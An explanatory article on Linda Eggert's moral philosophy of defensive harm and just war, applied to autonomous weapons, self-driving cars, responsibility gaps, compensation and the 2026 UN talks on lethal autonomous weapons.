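# Linda Eggert on responsibility gaps and delegating lethal decisions to machines

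## Linda Eggert and the ethics of defensive harm

Linda Eggert is a moral and political philosopher at Stanford University. She studies harm that people inflict for good reasons, in self-defence, in rescuing others and in war, and in recent years she has asked what changes when software makes the decision to harm. In 2013 a coalition called the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began to press for a ban on machines that determine whom to kill. Eggert (2022) pointed out in *Handle With Care* that nine years later there was no ban, and that China, Russia, Israel, South Korea, the US and the UK were investing heavily in such weapons. Many opponents worry that the machines will make mistakes, such as taking a child with a toy gun for a soldier. Eggert starts with the more basic questions of whom anyone may harm at all, and what they then owe to the people who get hurt.

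Eggert received her doctorate from Oxford in 2021. She has held fellowships at Harvard (at the Carr Center for Human Rights Policy and the Edmond and Lily Safra Center for Ethics), Stanford's McCoy Center for Ethics in Society, and Oxford, according to Stanford University's *Linda Eggert*. In 2023 she became an AI2050 Early Career Fellow with a project called "The Ethics of Delegating to AI", which its funder, Schmidt Sciences, outlines in *Linda Eggert*. She won the Frank Chapman Sharp Memorial Prize in 2023 and 2025. The prize goes to the best unpublished essay or monograph on the philosophy of war and peace, according to the University of Oxford's *The 2023 Frank Chapman Sharp Memorial Prize awarded to Linda Eggert*. She has been an assistant professor of philosophy at Stanford since 2025, according to Stanford University's *H&S welcomes 26 new faculty members* (2025). Many pages, including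 the American Philosophical Association's *APA announces Fall 2025 prize winners* (2025), are out of date and still place her at Oxford.

### An attacker, a victim and a bystander

Eggert's work on machines rests on a theory that philosophers developed for people. One case illustrates most of the theory. An attacker comes at a victim with a knife, meaning to kill her. She has a gun and no way to escape. If she fires, the bullet will kill the attacker, pass through him and break the arm of a bystander behind him. Most people would say that she may fire, but the justification for killing the attacker does not apply to harming the bystander.

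All three start out with a right not to be harmed. The victim's right gives the attacker a duty not to stab her, and she may enforce that duty by defending herself. *Necessity and Other-Defence* (Eggert 2024) sets out the standard view that the right not to be harmed gives other people duties to assist as well as duties not to harm, so a passer-by who could safely stop the attacker may have a duty to do so.

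Unlike the other two, the attacker is liable to harm, meaning that by his own conduct he has lost the right not to be harmed in this way. So the victim does not wrong him by shooting. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense*, the attacker in a case like this has no standing to complain, no claim to compensation afterwards and no permission to fight back.

Liability to defensive harm differs from guilt. The philosopher Jeff McMahan, whose book *Killing in War* (2009) shaped much of the current debate, holds that people are liable only in relation to some good that harming them can achieve. If an attacker drops his knife and runs, he may deserve prison, but the victim can no longer justifiably shoot him in self-defence, because the threat is over. McMahan's criterion for liability is moral responsibility for an objectively unjustified threat, which requires no ill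 will and can be met with very little responsibility. In one of his cases, a careful driver in a well-kept car loses control in a freak accident and is about to hit a pedestrian, who can survive only by blowing up the car with a grenade. McMahan counts the driver as liable because he chose to drive, while the pedestrian did nothing risky. In *Justifying Harm*, Rodin (2011) doubts that responsibility for an unjustified threat is enough to make someone liable. He lists fourteen relevant factors, eight about the person who poses the threat and six about the defender, including the size of each harm, the intention behind it and whether the person brings it about or merely lets it happen.

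The bystander has done nothing and keeps the right not to be harmed. If the victim may still fire, she needs a lesser-evil justification, which is that breaking the bystander's arm prevents something much worse. Philosophers say that she infringes the bystander's right, because she has a sufficient reason, whereas someone who breaks the bystander's arm for fun violates it.

Rodin shows that liability and lesser-evil justifications also count harms differently. If fifty men join in the attack, each is liable, and the victim may kill all fifty if she must to save herself, because their deaths do not add up to a reason against doing so. If there is only one attacker and he is a surgeon on whom five patients depend, his liability is unchanged. But if the bystander is the surgeon, the patients do count, because a lesser-evil justification must consider everyone the act affects, and the victim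 may have to refrain from shooting.

Whichever justification applies, the harm has to be necessary. If the victim could stop the attacker by knocking him unconscious, it is wrong to kill him. Philosophers disagree about why. Some hold that the attacker keeps his right against unnecessary harm, others that he loses it but killing him is wrong on separate grounds. The limits of what the victim can know complicate the requirement. Eggert gives the example of a victim who shoots an attacker when a kick to his weak knee would have stopped him. Shooting him was unnecessary given the facts, and so impermissible, but it may have been permissible given the evidence the victim had.

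The harm must also be proportionate, so a defender may do more to a murderer than to a pickpocket. McMahan distinguishes narrow proportionality, which governs harm to people who are liable to be harmed, from wide proportionality, which governs harm to people who are not. Killing the attacker to save a life is proportionate in the narrow sense, and breaking the bystander's arm in the process seems proportionate in the wide sense. But if the bullet would kill the bystander, McMahan (2016), in *The Limits of Self-Defense*, judges a killing of that sort disproportionate, assuming that death would not be substantially less bad for the bystander than for the victim. Harm that the defender intends is also harder to justify than harm she merely foresees, so she would need a much better reason to use the bystander as a shield.

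Afterwards, the bystander has a claim to an apology or compensation, but the attacker's family does not. The popular explanation is that the emergency outweighed the bystander's right but did not remove it, and compensation is owed because the right remains. Steel (2026), in *Compensation for Permissible Harm*, proposes instead that compensation is a fair payment for an exceptional permission to use what belongs to someone else in a way that causes harm. On either account, a person can owe compensation without having done anything wrong. Governments have been slow to admit this. In every significant military operation since the Korean War, the US has made "condolence payments" to at least some of the foreign civilians it harmed, but Bazargan-Forward (2026), in *Compensation and Necessity in War*, notes that it intended them as expressions of sympathy and accepted no moral or legal responsibility.

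Eggert published three papers in 2024 on parts of this theory that the simple case leaves open. *Necessity and Other-Defence* asks what necessity requires when more than one person could stop the attacker. Eggert argues that the requirement applies across everyone with the same defensive aim. So if the victim would have to kill the attacker, but a rescuer can and will stop him by breaking his finger, the victim may not, given the facts, kill him. The requirement is a comparison of different ways to reach one aim, and does not determine which of two victims a rescuer should save.

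The second paper, *Compensating beneficiaries* (Eggert 2024), argues that someone injured in a justified military rescue can have a claim to compensation even if they would have died without the rescue. This is because the right comparison is sometimes with what others ought to have done, rather than what would have happened without the rescue. The duty to pay need not fall on the rescuers.

In *Proportionality and the Prospect of Compensation*, Eggert argues that a disproportionate harm does not become proportionate because the victim may be compensated later. She thinks judgments of proportionality made in advance should depend on how far anyone could make up for the harm, so harms that can't be adequately compensated weigh more heavily. She treats failing to compensate afterwards as a separate wrong.

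### Whether war changes the rules

In a wartime version of this case, the attacker is a soldier in an invading army, the victim is a soldier defending her country, and the bystander is a civilian in the next house. On the traditional view, the two soldiers are equals. Each may kill the other, whatever cause they serve, even knowing that some civilians will die, provided that the number is not excessive and nobody aims at them. Michael Walzer gave this view its modern form in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). According to Lazar's *Just War Theory* (2017), it has dominated military academies and international legal circles ever since.

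Revisionists deny that war makes this difference. In their view, the same moral principles govern killing in war and killing anywhere else, though war involves larger numbers. The invader threatens people who have done nothing to lose their rights, so he is liable and the defender is not. He cannot plead self-defence when she shoots back, any more than the man with the knife could once his victim drew a gun. The civilian next door raises the lesser-evil question again. Lazar (2016), in *Notes to War*, observes that philosophers now give lesser-evil justification a larger place in war, to explain how rights can be overridden without being lost. The invader cannot use this justification. Eggert argues in *Handle With Care* that no harm is proportionate to an unjust aim.

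Traditionalists and revisionists disagree partly about who acts in a war. Walzer holds that political communities fight wars and matter in their own right, while many revisionists hold that only individuals act and matter. Traditionalists also object that revisionists tend to argue from tidy invented cases in which everybody knows the facts, and say little about fear, trauma or loyalty to fellow soldiers. The objection is fair, and it applies to the street attack example too.

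A more damaging objection concerns invaders who want only land. If the right of national defence comes from individual rights to life and liberty, and the invaders will kill only those who resist, it is hard to explain why anyone may kill to stop them. Some revisionists answer that nobody can know in advance that an invasion will stay bloodless. Others answer that people's political interests can be important enough together to justify a war. Lazar, whose own sympathies are broadly traditionalist, thinks that revisionists have found real flaws in Walzer's arguments, but that a theory of war based on individual self-defence alone is incomplete. Barry and Christie take a position in between in *The Moral Equality of Combatants*, defending a version of the doctrine on which soldiers on opposing sides are sometimes moral equals and sometimes not.

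Revisionists seldom want to rewrite the laws of war, which give both sides the same permission to fight. To explain why, Lazar imagines a society where assault is so common that the only way to keep deaths down is to legalise every assault short of murder. That law might be the best one available, but it would still be wrong to beat up a neighbour.

Eggert is a revisionist, and she defends revisionism against the charge that it is incoherent to call so much killing in war wrong and yet want it to remain legal. She draws on theories of justice, which separate fundamental principles from the rules that regulate a society. She treats the morality of war as a matter of principles and the laws of war as rules, so the two can differ without contradiction. Much of her later work depends on her revisionism. Anyone who agrees with Walzer that an invader may legitimately target a defending soldier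 will already disagree with Eggert about whom a machine may kill.

### Autonomous weapons and autonomised harming

Eggert adopts the International Committee of the Red Cross's working definition of an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. "Select" covers searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking a target, and "attack" covers damaging or neutralising it as well as destroying it. A weapon can still count as autonomous if a human supervises it. Heller (2023) quotes a US Department of Defense directive of January 2023 that includes systems whose operators can override them, so long as the weapon can select and engage targets without further input. Heller gives the example of the Phalanx close-in weapons system, which militaries have long used for defence. Eggert's main concern is with weapons that target people.

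Eggert uses a broader term, autonomised harming, for harm where an algorithm rather than a person decides whether to harm and whom. The term covers self-driving cars as well as weapons. It excludes harm by remote control, because a drone pilot who fires a missile from another continent has still chosen the target. It also excludes automated harming, such as when a gun wired to a door shoots anyone who opens it, because the gun carries out a fixed step and does not decide whom to shoot.

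The word "autonomised" also implies that somebody decided to make the system autonomous. Its autonomy is a matter of degree, and although it originates in a human decision, Eggert assumes for the sake of argument that the system's subsequent actions are its own. She means narrow AI, which performs a specific task such as identifying hostile targets, and she leaves aside whether a machine could be conscious.

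When the victim's bullet breaks the bystander's arm, the victim chose to fire and can answer for it. If an autonomous weapon fires the same shot, there may be no such person. A responsibility gap occurs when a machine causes harm and it would be unfair to hold anyone morally responsible for it.

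## Which rules should govern machines that harm people

Someone can be responsible for wronging the bystander only if the bystander was wronged, and that is less obvious when a machine fires the shot. On the theory Eggert starts from, violating a right means breaching the corresponding duty, and machines have no duties. So even if an autonomous weapon kills an innocent person for no reason, it is hard to see how it could have violated that person's rights.

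Eggert calls this condition Agency Without Duties. In people, the freedom to act comes with duties that limit it. Small children and animals lack the understanding and self-control that duties require, so nobody regards them as fully autonomous. An autonomous weapon also lacks these capacities, but its makers let it act on its own.

The easy answer is that a person, such as the programmer or the officer who activated the weapon, had the duty and violated the victim's rights. Eggert's puzzle concerns cases, if there are any, in which the system acts so independently that nobody can trace the harm to a human breach of duty. One reply is that engineers could build machines to act as though they had duties. Eggert finds this unsatisfying because such machines would not understand what they were doing. She also considers two replies that describe what happened to the victim differently.

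According to the Bad Luck Approach, a person killed by an autonomous weapon is like someone who dies in a landslide or a shark attack. The death is terrible, but nobody has wronged the victim. Eggert thinks this can't be right for people who have done nothing to make themselves liable. She compares a pedestrian run over by a reckless driver, who is wronged, with one hit by a trolley that the wind set rolling, who is merely unlucky. A pedestrian killed by a self-driving car doesn't seem to fit either description. She adds that harming people who keep their rights should have consequences, such as a claim to compensation. That point is weaker, because people can have such claims even when nobody did wrong, as the bystander with the broken arm does. The contrast with the wind is more persuasive because, unlike the wind, the car was there by someone's choice. But this moves the explanation back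 towards a human being, as in the easy answer.

The philosopher Judith Thomson argued in *The Realm of Rights* that something can violate a right without being a moral agent, which would mean that the machine itself could violate the victim's rights. McMahan objected that a falling boulder or a charging tiger can't be under any moral constraint, so it can't violate a right. Eggert finds Thomson's view oddly appealing for machines, since it would give their victims the stronger claim to compensation that victims of wrongs have. But she doubts that it works. It would probably require a new category of moral agent, one that can violate duties but can't meaningfully fulfil them. It also implies that if the weapon violates its victim's rights, so does the boulder, and so it can't explain why the two deaths seem different.

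Eggert does not solve the puzzle. She insists only that the rights of the people at risk should remain the main test of whether harming them is permissible, even when a machine harms them, whereas most of the debate about autonomous weapons applies a different test.

### Why obeying the laws of war is not enough

The roboticist Ronald Arkin wrote that autonomous weapons "must be constrained to adhere to the same laws as humans" or stay off the battlefield. Many opponents of the weapons agree with him about the standard and doubt only that machines could meet it. In *Handle With Care*, Eggert argues that the standard itself is wrong. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

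1. The laws of war permit some killing that is morally wrong.
2. This is defensible, because human soldiers act under duress and in ignorance, and so are often not to blame.
3. Machines have no such excuses.
4. So the law should not extend the same permission to machines, and a machine that obeys the laws of war perfectly may still kill people wrongfully.

Premise 1 follows from her revisionism. The 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions prohibits attacks in which the expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the military advantage. This rule applies whatever the war is for. Russian soldiers in Ukraine may therefore lawfully kill civilians as a side effect of an attack, provided the harm isn't excessive relative to Russia's military gain. They may also lawfully kill Ukrainian soldiers, who have lost no rights by defending their country.

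Eggert doesn't want to take this permission away from human soldiers. It is hard to think carefully on a battlefield, and soldiers can seldom tell which of the people they face are liable. Some soldiers fight under threat, and others because somebody lied to them, like the Russian soldiers who believed they were freeing Ukrainians from "fascist monsters". Such people may do wrong without being blameworthy, and she thinks it would be unfair to forbid them to defend their own lives. A machine, by contrast, is neither innocent nor guilty and doesn't experience the battlefield.

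The second of these claims is the weakest, because excuses are only one reason for having permissive laws. Legalising assault in Lazar's imagined society would keep deaths down whether or not the attackers were frightened or misled. The laws of war may work the same way. If a treaty allowed only the just side's machines to fire, both sides would call themselves just. Eggert mentions such reasons, including the fear that any challenge to the equal treatment of soldiers would destabilise a fragile system, but she sets them aside. They apply to machines as much as to people, so she needs to answer them.

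Eggert considers the objection that an autonomous weapon is only a tool. A commander may deploy one while sincerely but wrongly believing that the war is just, intending no harm to civilians and having judged that any such harm would not be excessive. According to the objection, if the law is right to tolerate this commander's mistakes with artillery, it should also tolerate them with a weapon that picks its own targets.

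Eggert replies that what justifies letting human soldiers harm innocent people does not automatically justify letting machines do it. She also thinks the objection takes the questions in the wrong order. In her view, people can use autonomous weapons justly only if autonomised harming can itself be just, so philosophers have to work out what the machine may do before they work out what its user may do with it.

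This reply shows that the permission needs a separate defence when machines do the killing, but such a defence may still be available. Some of the excuses also apply to the commander, who may have heard the same lies as the soldiers at the front. Others don't, since a commander at a desk is not shooting to stay alive, but the same is true of a drone pilot. If the soldier's fear and confusion justify the permission, it should weaken as soldiers get further from danger, whether or not their weapons are autonomous. An autonomous weapon can also guard a trench full of frightened conscripts, and then the lives that made it seem unfair to forbid self-defence are again at stake.

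### Human control as a way to ensure compliance

Many people who fear that machines will break the law want to keep humans in control of them. The campaigning organisation Human Rights Watch argued that machines would struggle to replicate the human qualities needed to tell civilians or surrendering soldiers from fighters, and to weigh harm to civilians against military advantage. A person in control could also stop a malfunctioning weapon before it attacked civilians. Eggert calls this case for human control the Compliance Argument in *Rethinking 'Meaningful Human Control'*, her chapter in *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems* (2024).

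Eggert accepts that human control may help ensure that machines follow the laws of war, but she has already argued that following those laws isn't enough. So she replaces the original worry with the Broad Compliance Problem, her term for the worry that autonomous weapons might be unable to follow whatever principles turn out to apply to them. Human control could still be a remedy, but the people in control would need to know those principles and sometimes hold back when the law allows them to fire. They would also have to intervene so closely that the weapon might no longer count as autonomous.

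Heller, the lawyer cited earlier on the US directive, argues in a 2023 article that critics compare machines with an imaginary soldier who sees clearly, reasons well and keeps calm, whereas real soldiers misperceive, panic and take revenge. This is a good reply to anyone who wants to ban machines because they comply with the rules less well than humans do. It is a weaker reply to Eggert, who relies on the same facts about soldiers. She thinks the law is lenient with people because of human weaknesses, and that machines should have to meet a higher standard because they don't share those weaknesses.

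### The alternatives, and the talks in Geneva

If the laws of war are too permissive for machines, something has to replace or supplement them. Eggert sketches four possibilities in *Handle With Care* without fully endorsing any.

Governments could keep the laws of war for human soldiers and write a stricter code that lets machines harm people only when those people are overwhelmingly likely to be liable. Eggert herself calls separate laws for separate weapons impossibly impracticable. Lawyers would have to define autonomy, distinguish its degrees, and determine who is liable.

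Eggert thinks it would arguably be better to give human rights law a larger role in war generally. Human rights law fits a morality of individual rights better than the laws of war do, and it covers policing and counterterrorism, where governments may use the same machines. But how the two bodies of law fit together is fiercely disputed, and in the UN talks India and Israel opposed any reference to human rights law.

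Until such a framework is feasible, governments could let machines attack only property, or use only non-lethal force against people, such as sound waves or lasers that don't blind. Eggert points out that militaries already use both kinds of systems.

The simpler rules, such as a ban on targeting people, don't depend on which side is in the right, an advantage that Eggert doesn't discuss. On her theory, a rule that machines may harm only liable people would leave an invading army's machines with almost no permissible human targets. But no government admits to being the invader in the wrong, so each would programme its machines to treat the other side's soldiers as liable, and not much would change. The ban still has gaps, since a machine that destroys a tank will usually kill the crew. Non-lethal force still raises the moral question too, because a bystander has a right not to have an arm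 broken.

Diplomats have not got past the question of whether there should be binding rules at all. Their main forum, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, has 128 member states and decides by consensus. In 2023 the members told a group of government experts to draft elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". The Netherlands, which chaired the group, developed a draft from 2024. In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 supported that position, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that nearly 130 countries agreed on 5 September 2026 on a text that defines these weapons. Support is wider still in the UN General Assembly, where a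 single state can't block a resolution. There, 163 states supported a resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

The members met again in Geneva in November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating rules to limit machines that kill without human control or accountability. *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (The News International, 2026) reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules but the US, Russia and Israel were opposed, and that some formal meetings were cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure. The talks ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026) describes this as a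 softened outcome with no commitment to binding rules, but the Swiss foreign ministry welcomed a mandate to begin drafting an instrument, in a statement reproduced in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026).

A treaty requiring human control would give campaigners much of what they want, but Eggert argues that wrongful killing would remain lawful unless the treaty also changed whom the weapons may kill.

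### Self-driving cars and Double Divergence

Eggert's claim that machines need stricter rules than soldiers is part of a more general view she calls Double Divergence. She thinks machines are an exception, in two ways, to the revisionist view that the same principles govern harm in the street and harm in war. First, she argues that the principles for self-driving cars differ from those for autonomous weapons, because a car should minimise overall harm while a weapon should attack only people who are liable. Second, both sets of principles differ from those that apply to a human driver or soldier in the same situation.

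Within limits, people may put their own lives first. Most people think, for example, that someone who could save five strangers only by dying may refuse. If a self-driving car can protect either its passenger or a larger number of people outside, and it acts on the passenger's behalf, it might seem entitled to give the passenger the same priority. But governments have to treat every citizen's life as equally valuable, so perhaps they must require cars to be impartial. Eggert calls this the Problem of Partiality, which includes the question of whether the manufacturer, the state or the owner has the authority to choose the car's settings. She doesn't resolve the problem, but she argues that if governments must forbid a car to do for its passenger what the passenger could permissibly do, then different principles apply to cars and people.

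That conclusion may be stronger than the example supports. A government also has to be impartial when it writes traffic laws for human drivers, and nobody infers that driving has its own morality. The change is that somebody now decides in advance, for everyone, what drivers used to decide in a split second. Eggert's distinction between fundamental principles and the rules that regulate a society seems to fit this change well. The difference between cars and weapons may not be fundamental either. People in a car's path are seldom liable to harm, so hitting a pedestrian usually needs a lesser-evil justification, while weapons are used around attackers as well as bystanders. Both sets of instructions could follow from one theory of liability and lesser evils.

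The comparison between weapons and soldiers has a similar difficulty. Eggert reasons that soldiers often have an excuse for killing innocent people and machines never do, so the principles of just conduct must be considerably more restrictive for machines. But an excuse removes blame without making the act permissible. On her view, the deceived soldier who kills a defender still does something wrong, so the moral prohibition is already as strict for him as it could be for a machine. The difference in excuses may be a good reason for different laws, but it doesn't show that different moral principles apply. Eggert presents this part of the argument as only a cursory sketch.

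### The robot on the footbridge

Double Divergence mostly makes the rules for machines stricter, but Eggert also describes a way delegation might loosen them. In a well-known pair of cases, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one, somebody can turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the other, the only way to stop it is to push a person off a footbridge into its path. Many people think turning the trolley is permissible and pushing the person is not, although one dies and five live either way. A common explanation is that the pusher uses someone as a means, while the death on the side track is an unintended side effect.

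Eggert suggests that pushing is wrong at least partly because it reveals something about how the person who pushes treats others. That reason doesn't apply to a robot on the footbridge, so pushing might be permissible for the robot even though it would be wrong for a human. Eggert worries that handing a wrongful act to a machine might therefore make it permissible, which she calls the Problem of Perverting Permissibility. If the robot may push, it is hard to say why nobody may put it on the bridge, but it is also hard to see how anyone could be allowed to have a robot do what no human may do.

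A second pair of cases contrasts a tactical bomber, who destroys an enemy weapons factory foreseeing that some civilians nearby will die, with a terror bomber, who kills civilians on purpose to demoralise the enemy. Suppose an autonomous weapon destroys a factory and kills the civilians next to it. If it was pursuing a just aim and calculated that the deaths were unavoidable and proportionate, there may be a lesser-evil justification. If hackers redirected it at the civilians and the factory just happened to be in the way, there is none. An observer who can't find out why the weapon fired can't tell which of these happened. Even if the observer had full access to the software, it would be unclear whether an objective in a program is enough like an intention for the distinction between the two bombers to apply.

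Whether the objection to using people applies to the person who deploys a machine depends on what that person knew. Someone who puts a robot on the footbridge so that it will push the next passer-by uses that passer-by as a means, just as they would by pushing them by hand. A programmer who tells a robot to minimise deaths, and who realises that this will sometimes involve pushing people, has no particular victim in mind but has still approved of using people in this way. In both cases the objection applies to a human being, even though a machine does the pushing. The problem of missing reasons remains when a machine arrives at the tactic by itself and nobody foresaw it, because the people who deployed it may have been careless but didn't intend to use anyone.

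For those cases, Eggert suggests looking at the victim instead of the agent. The person on the footbridge has the same right not to be killed whether a human or a robot pushes them. Programmers might therefore give an autonomous weapon a simple rule, such as never to kill civilians. This would prevent machines from becoming more permissive than people, but it would also rule out the tactical bomber's raid, which a human pilot may sometimes be justified in carrying out.

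## Responsibility gaps and human control over weapons

Whatever rules a machine follows, it will sometimes kill people it should have spared. Responsibility is clear when someone uses the weapon to commit a crime, as when an engineer programs it to hunt civilians or an officer launches it in an unlawful attack. In a survey of the debate, *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS*, Oimann (2023) calls these easy cases. In hard cases, the machine causes harm that nobody intended, and nobody was careless.

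### Sparrow's argument and its rivals

Suppose an autonomous weapon deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. If a pilot had done this, a court could try the pilot for a war crime. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, asked who should answer for it when there is no pilot. The programmers built the weapon to make its own choices and could not predict this one. The commander deployed the weapon but didn't pick the target, so blaming the commander means holding someone "entirely responsible for actions over which they had no control". Danaher (2017), in *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, calls the passage containing that phrase the classic statement of the argument. The machine can't be held responsible either, because nobody can punish it. Sparrow holds that fighting a just war requires someone who can justly answer for the deaths in it, so he concludes that using such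 weapons would be unethical.

The argument applies only to machines that are independent enough to relieve people of responsibility but too unlike people to bear it themselves. In *Autonomised harming*, Eggert (2023) sets out two rival positions that both deny the machines fit this description.

One position traces the harm back to people. In the version Eggert calls the Fault View, a commander who knew that the weapon might kill the wrong people may have been reckless to launch it, and one who didn't know may have been negligent. But this doesn't cover every case. A commander who knows that a small risk remains, takes every sensible precaution and reasonably judges that the attack is worth it is neither reckless nor negligent, even if the weapon then kills a child.

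Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, whom Eggert cites for this position, answer such cases by comparing the weapon to a bridge, as Oimann explains. Engineers have to make a bridge reliable up to an agreed level, and drivers have to respect its weight limit. If it collapses because an engineer ignored changes in temperature, or because a driver took an overloaded lorry across, somebody is responsible. If it collapses in a once-a-century storm that it was never supposed to withstand, perhaps nobody is. Simpson and Müller therefore treat some deaths as accidents rather than tracing every death to a person.

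According to the other position, machines resemble social institutions. Eggert cites Michael Robillard, who argues in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* that autonomous weapons are not morally problematic in principle. On this view, finding out who is responsible for a weapon's actions is like finding out who is responsible for a ministry's, where many people's decisions combine into a result that none of them chose. This is often difficult, but the problem is much older than autonomous weapons.

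Eggert thinks both positions risk underestimating how far a machine's actions are its own. A program can follow fixed rules and still be impossible to predict or control. She adds that autonomy comes in degrees, so the same weapon may do some things independently and others under human control, and a theory of accountability has to distinguish between them. But unpredictability alone doesn't remove responsibility. Someone who lets a tiger loose in a busy street is clearly responsible if it attacks, even though they couldn't predict whom it would attack.

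According to Eggert, all three positions assume that autonomised harming is permissible only if accountability for it is possible. She calls this the Accountability Condition. Sparrow relies on it openly. It fits Simpson and Müller less well, since they accept that nobody will be accountable for some deaths. They could require only that somebody is accountable for how reliable the weapon must be and for whether it meets that standard, which is a much easier condition to satisfy.

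### Compensation without moral responsibility

Eggert's own answer starts with why people want someone to be responsible. If they want to punish someone justly, that person must be culpable. Culpability requires moral responsibility, so a responsibility gap rules out just punishment.

Compensating victims requires much less than punishing someone does. A defender who breaks a bystander's arm can owe compensation without being at fault. Eggert goes further and argues that people can owe it without being morally responsible for the harm. They may owe it because they caused the harm, because they belong to the community that caused it, or because they benefited from an injustice. States can owe reparations for an unjust war, and victims of historical injustice can keep their claims after everyone who wronged them has died. So if an autonomous weapon kills a farmer, a government may owe his family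 compensation even if no programmer or commander is responsible for his death. Eggert concludes that responsibility gaps need not trouble us unless we are concerned with punishment.

That exception is large, because Sparrow was asking about war crimes, for which people want trials, and Eggert's argument gives them nobody to try. Families also want more than money. The US already pays the relatives of some civilians it kills without accepting responsibility, and few people would say that this is all it owes them. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that the gap is several problems, and that culpability is only one of them. Another is that nobody may be able to explain to the people affected why the harm happened, even if a state compensates them.

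Kiener (2022), in *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?*, asks whether people can take responsibility for harm done by AI simply by volunteering to. Eggert calls this idea the Acceptance View and compares it to signing a waiver. Whoever uses a self-driving car or an autonomous weapon would agree in advance to answer for what it does. The natural reason to ask this of users is that they expect to benefit, especially if the machine puts their interests first.

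Eggert sees a difficulty with appealing to the principle that beneficiaries should pay. The principle usually applies to people who gained from an injustice, or helps to divide a burden among people none of whom is liable for it. Here the expected benefit may be fewer deaths, which is also what justifies using the machine. She leaves open whether anyone could have a duty to accept responsibility and whether others could enforce it. The proposal also works better for compensation than for punishment, because an officer can promise to pay for whatever a weapon does, as an insurer does, but doesn't become guilty by promising to take the blame.

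### Ten deaths or four

Eggert thinks victims can still be owed compensation when there is a responsibility gap, but she sees the loss of accountability as a reason not to delegate harm to machines. She thinks putting wrongs right is valuable in itself, and that a world where wrongdoers owe the remedy is in better moral order than one where the duty falls to whoever can afford it or belongs to the relevant group. She concludes that our ability to put wrongs right is worth protecting, and calls this claim the Rectificatory Imperative.

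Eggert argues that the prospect of a remedy doesn't make a harm any more permissible, so an army can't justify killing people by promising to make amends later, as if buying a medieval indulgence. The prospect of a remedy only means that, of two otherwise equal worlds, the one where people can remedy wrongs is better. In war the remedy is often poor, because nobody can compensate the dead.

The imperative conflicts with the main argument for the machines, which is that they may kill fewer innocent people. In an invented example, an army has to clear a town and can send either soldiers or autonomous weapons. The soldiers would wrongfully kill ten civilians, and courts would identify and punish those responsible. The weapons would kill four civilians, and nobody would be responsible. Everything else is the same.

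Eggert says that preferring more harm just to have someone to hold accountable would seem "fetishistic". Whoever sends the soldiers for that reason lets six more people die and treats them as a means of serving a system of justice. She also thinks the preference is incoherent. Wrongs matter because people have rights, so it makes no sense to sacrifice more people's rights to make the deaths count as proper wrongs.

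If the soldiers would kill four people and the weapons would also kill four, the imperative favours the soldiers. It is less clear what Eggert would say if the soldiers would kill five and the weapons four. Her objection seems to apply to any preference for more harm, which would make accountability little more than a tie-breaker. But she also writes that rectification may in principle outweigh other considerations, and that its importance may vary from case to case. These remarks would be consistent if accountability could outweigh considerations such as cost or speed, but not lives. Eggert doesn't choose this or any other solution, and says only that on any workable theory the ultimate concern should be to prevent violations of rights.

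The example also oversimplifies the choice by fixing the number of deaths, because the threat of punishment affects how many people die. If commanders know that no one will be held accountable for what the weapons do, they may use them more often and in more crowded places, and the four deaths may become twenty. Accountability would then help prevent harm, so insisting on it would not be fetishistic.

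The four also don't have to be among the ten. Eggert makes this point about self-driving cars, which may save people whom drunk or tired drivers would have killed, but kill others who would have been safe. She asks whether decisions to deploy machines should take this into account, and leaves the question open.

### Whether the gap is new, and whether it matters

Soldiers leave responsibility gaps too, since a soldier who kills a civilian by honest mistake commits no war crime. Heller concludes that the gap left by autonomous weapons matters only if it is larger than the one armies already leave, according to *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), a reply to him. In the invented example, this comparison strengthens the case for the weapons, because in a real war courts would punish somebody for only some of the ten deaths. But a soldier who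 made an honest mistake can still explain what happened and apologise, which a weapon can't do.

Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, is less worried about these gaps than Eggert. He argues that people who worry about them need to say more about when they occur and why they matter. Champagne replies that it makes no sense to accept that responsibility gaps exist and be indifferent to them, just as it makes no sense to speak of calamities that bother nobody.

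This objection depends on what "gap" means. A calamity is bad by definition, but if a gap is simply a case where nobody is to blame, then every fatal landslide creates a gap, and we need a further argument to show that something is missing. Eggert offers one in the Rectificatory Imperative. She can agree with Königs that a gap is often tolerable and with Champagne that it is still a loss.

### Human control as a chance to intervene

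Many campaigners want to avoid the responsibility gap by keeping people in control of weapons. Human Rights Watch has argued that human control would help weapons comply with the law and ensure that someone could be punished for a weapon's unlawful acts. Eggert examines the argument about punishment in her chapter in *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems*. She takes meaningful human control to mean direct, real-time control over life-and-death decisions. She argues that such control matters less than it seems if the aim is compensation, because a state can owe compensation whether or not anyone was in control.

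She then proposes a version she considers more promising. If people can stop a weapon and wrongly fail to do so, the harm is also a human omission, and people can be responsible for what they fail to prevent. Suppose an operator watches a drone approach a funeral it has misidentified as a military convoy, and she doesn't press the button that would call it off. The operator is then to blame for the deaths. On Eggert's proposal, human control matters for responsibility mainly because it puts someone in this operator's position.

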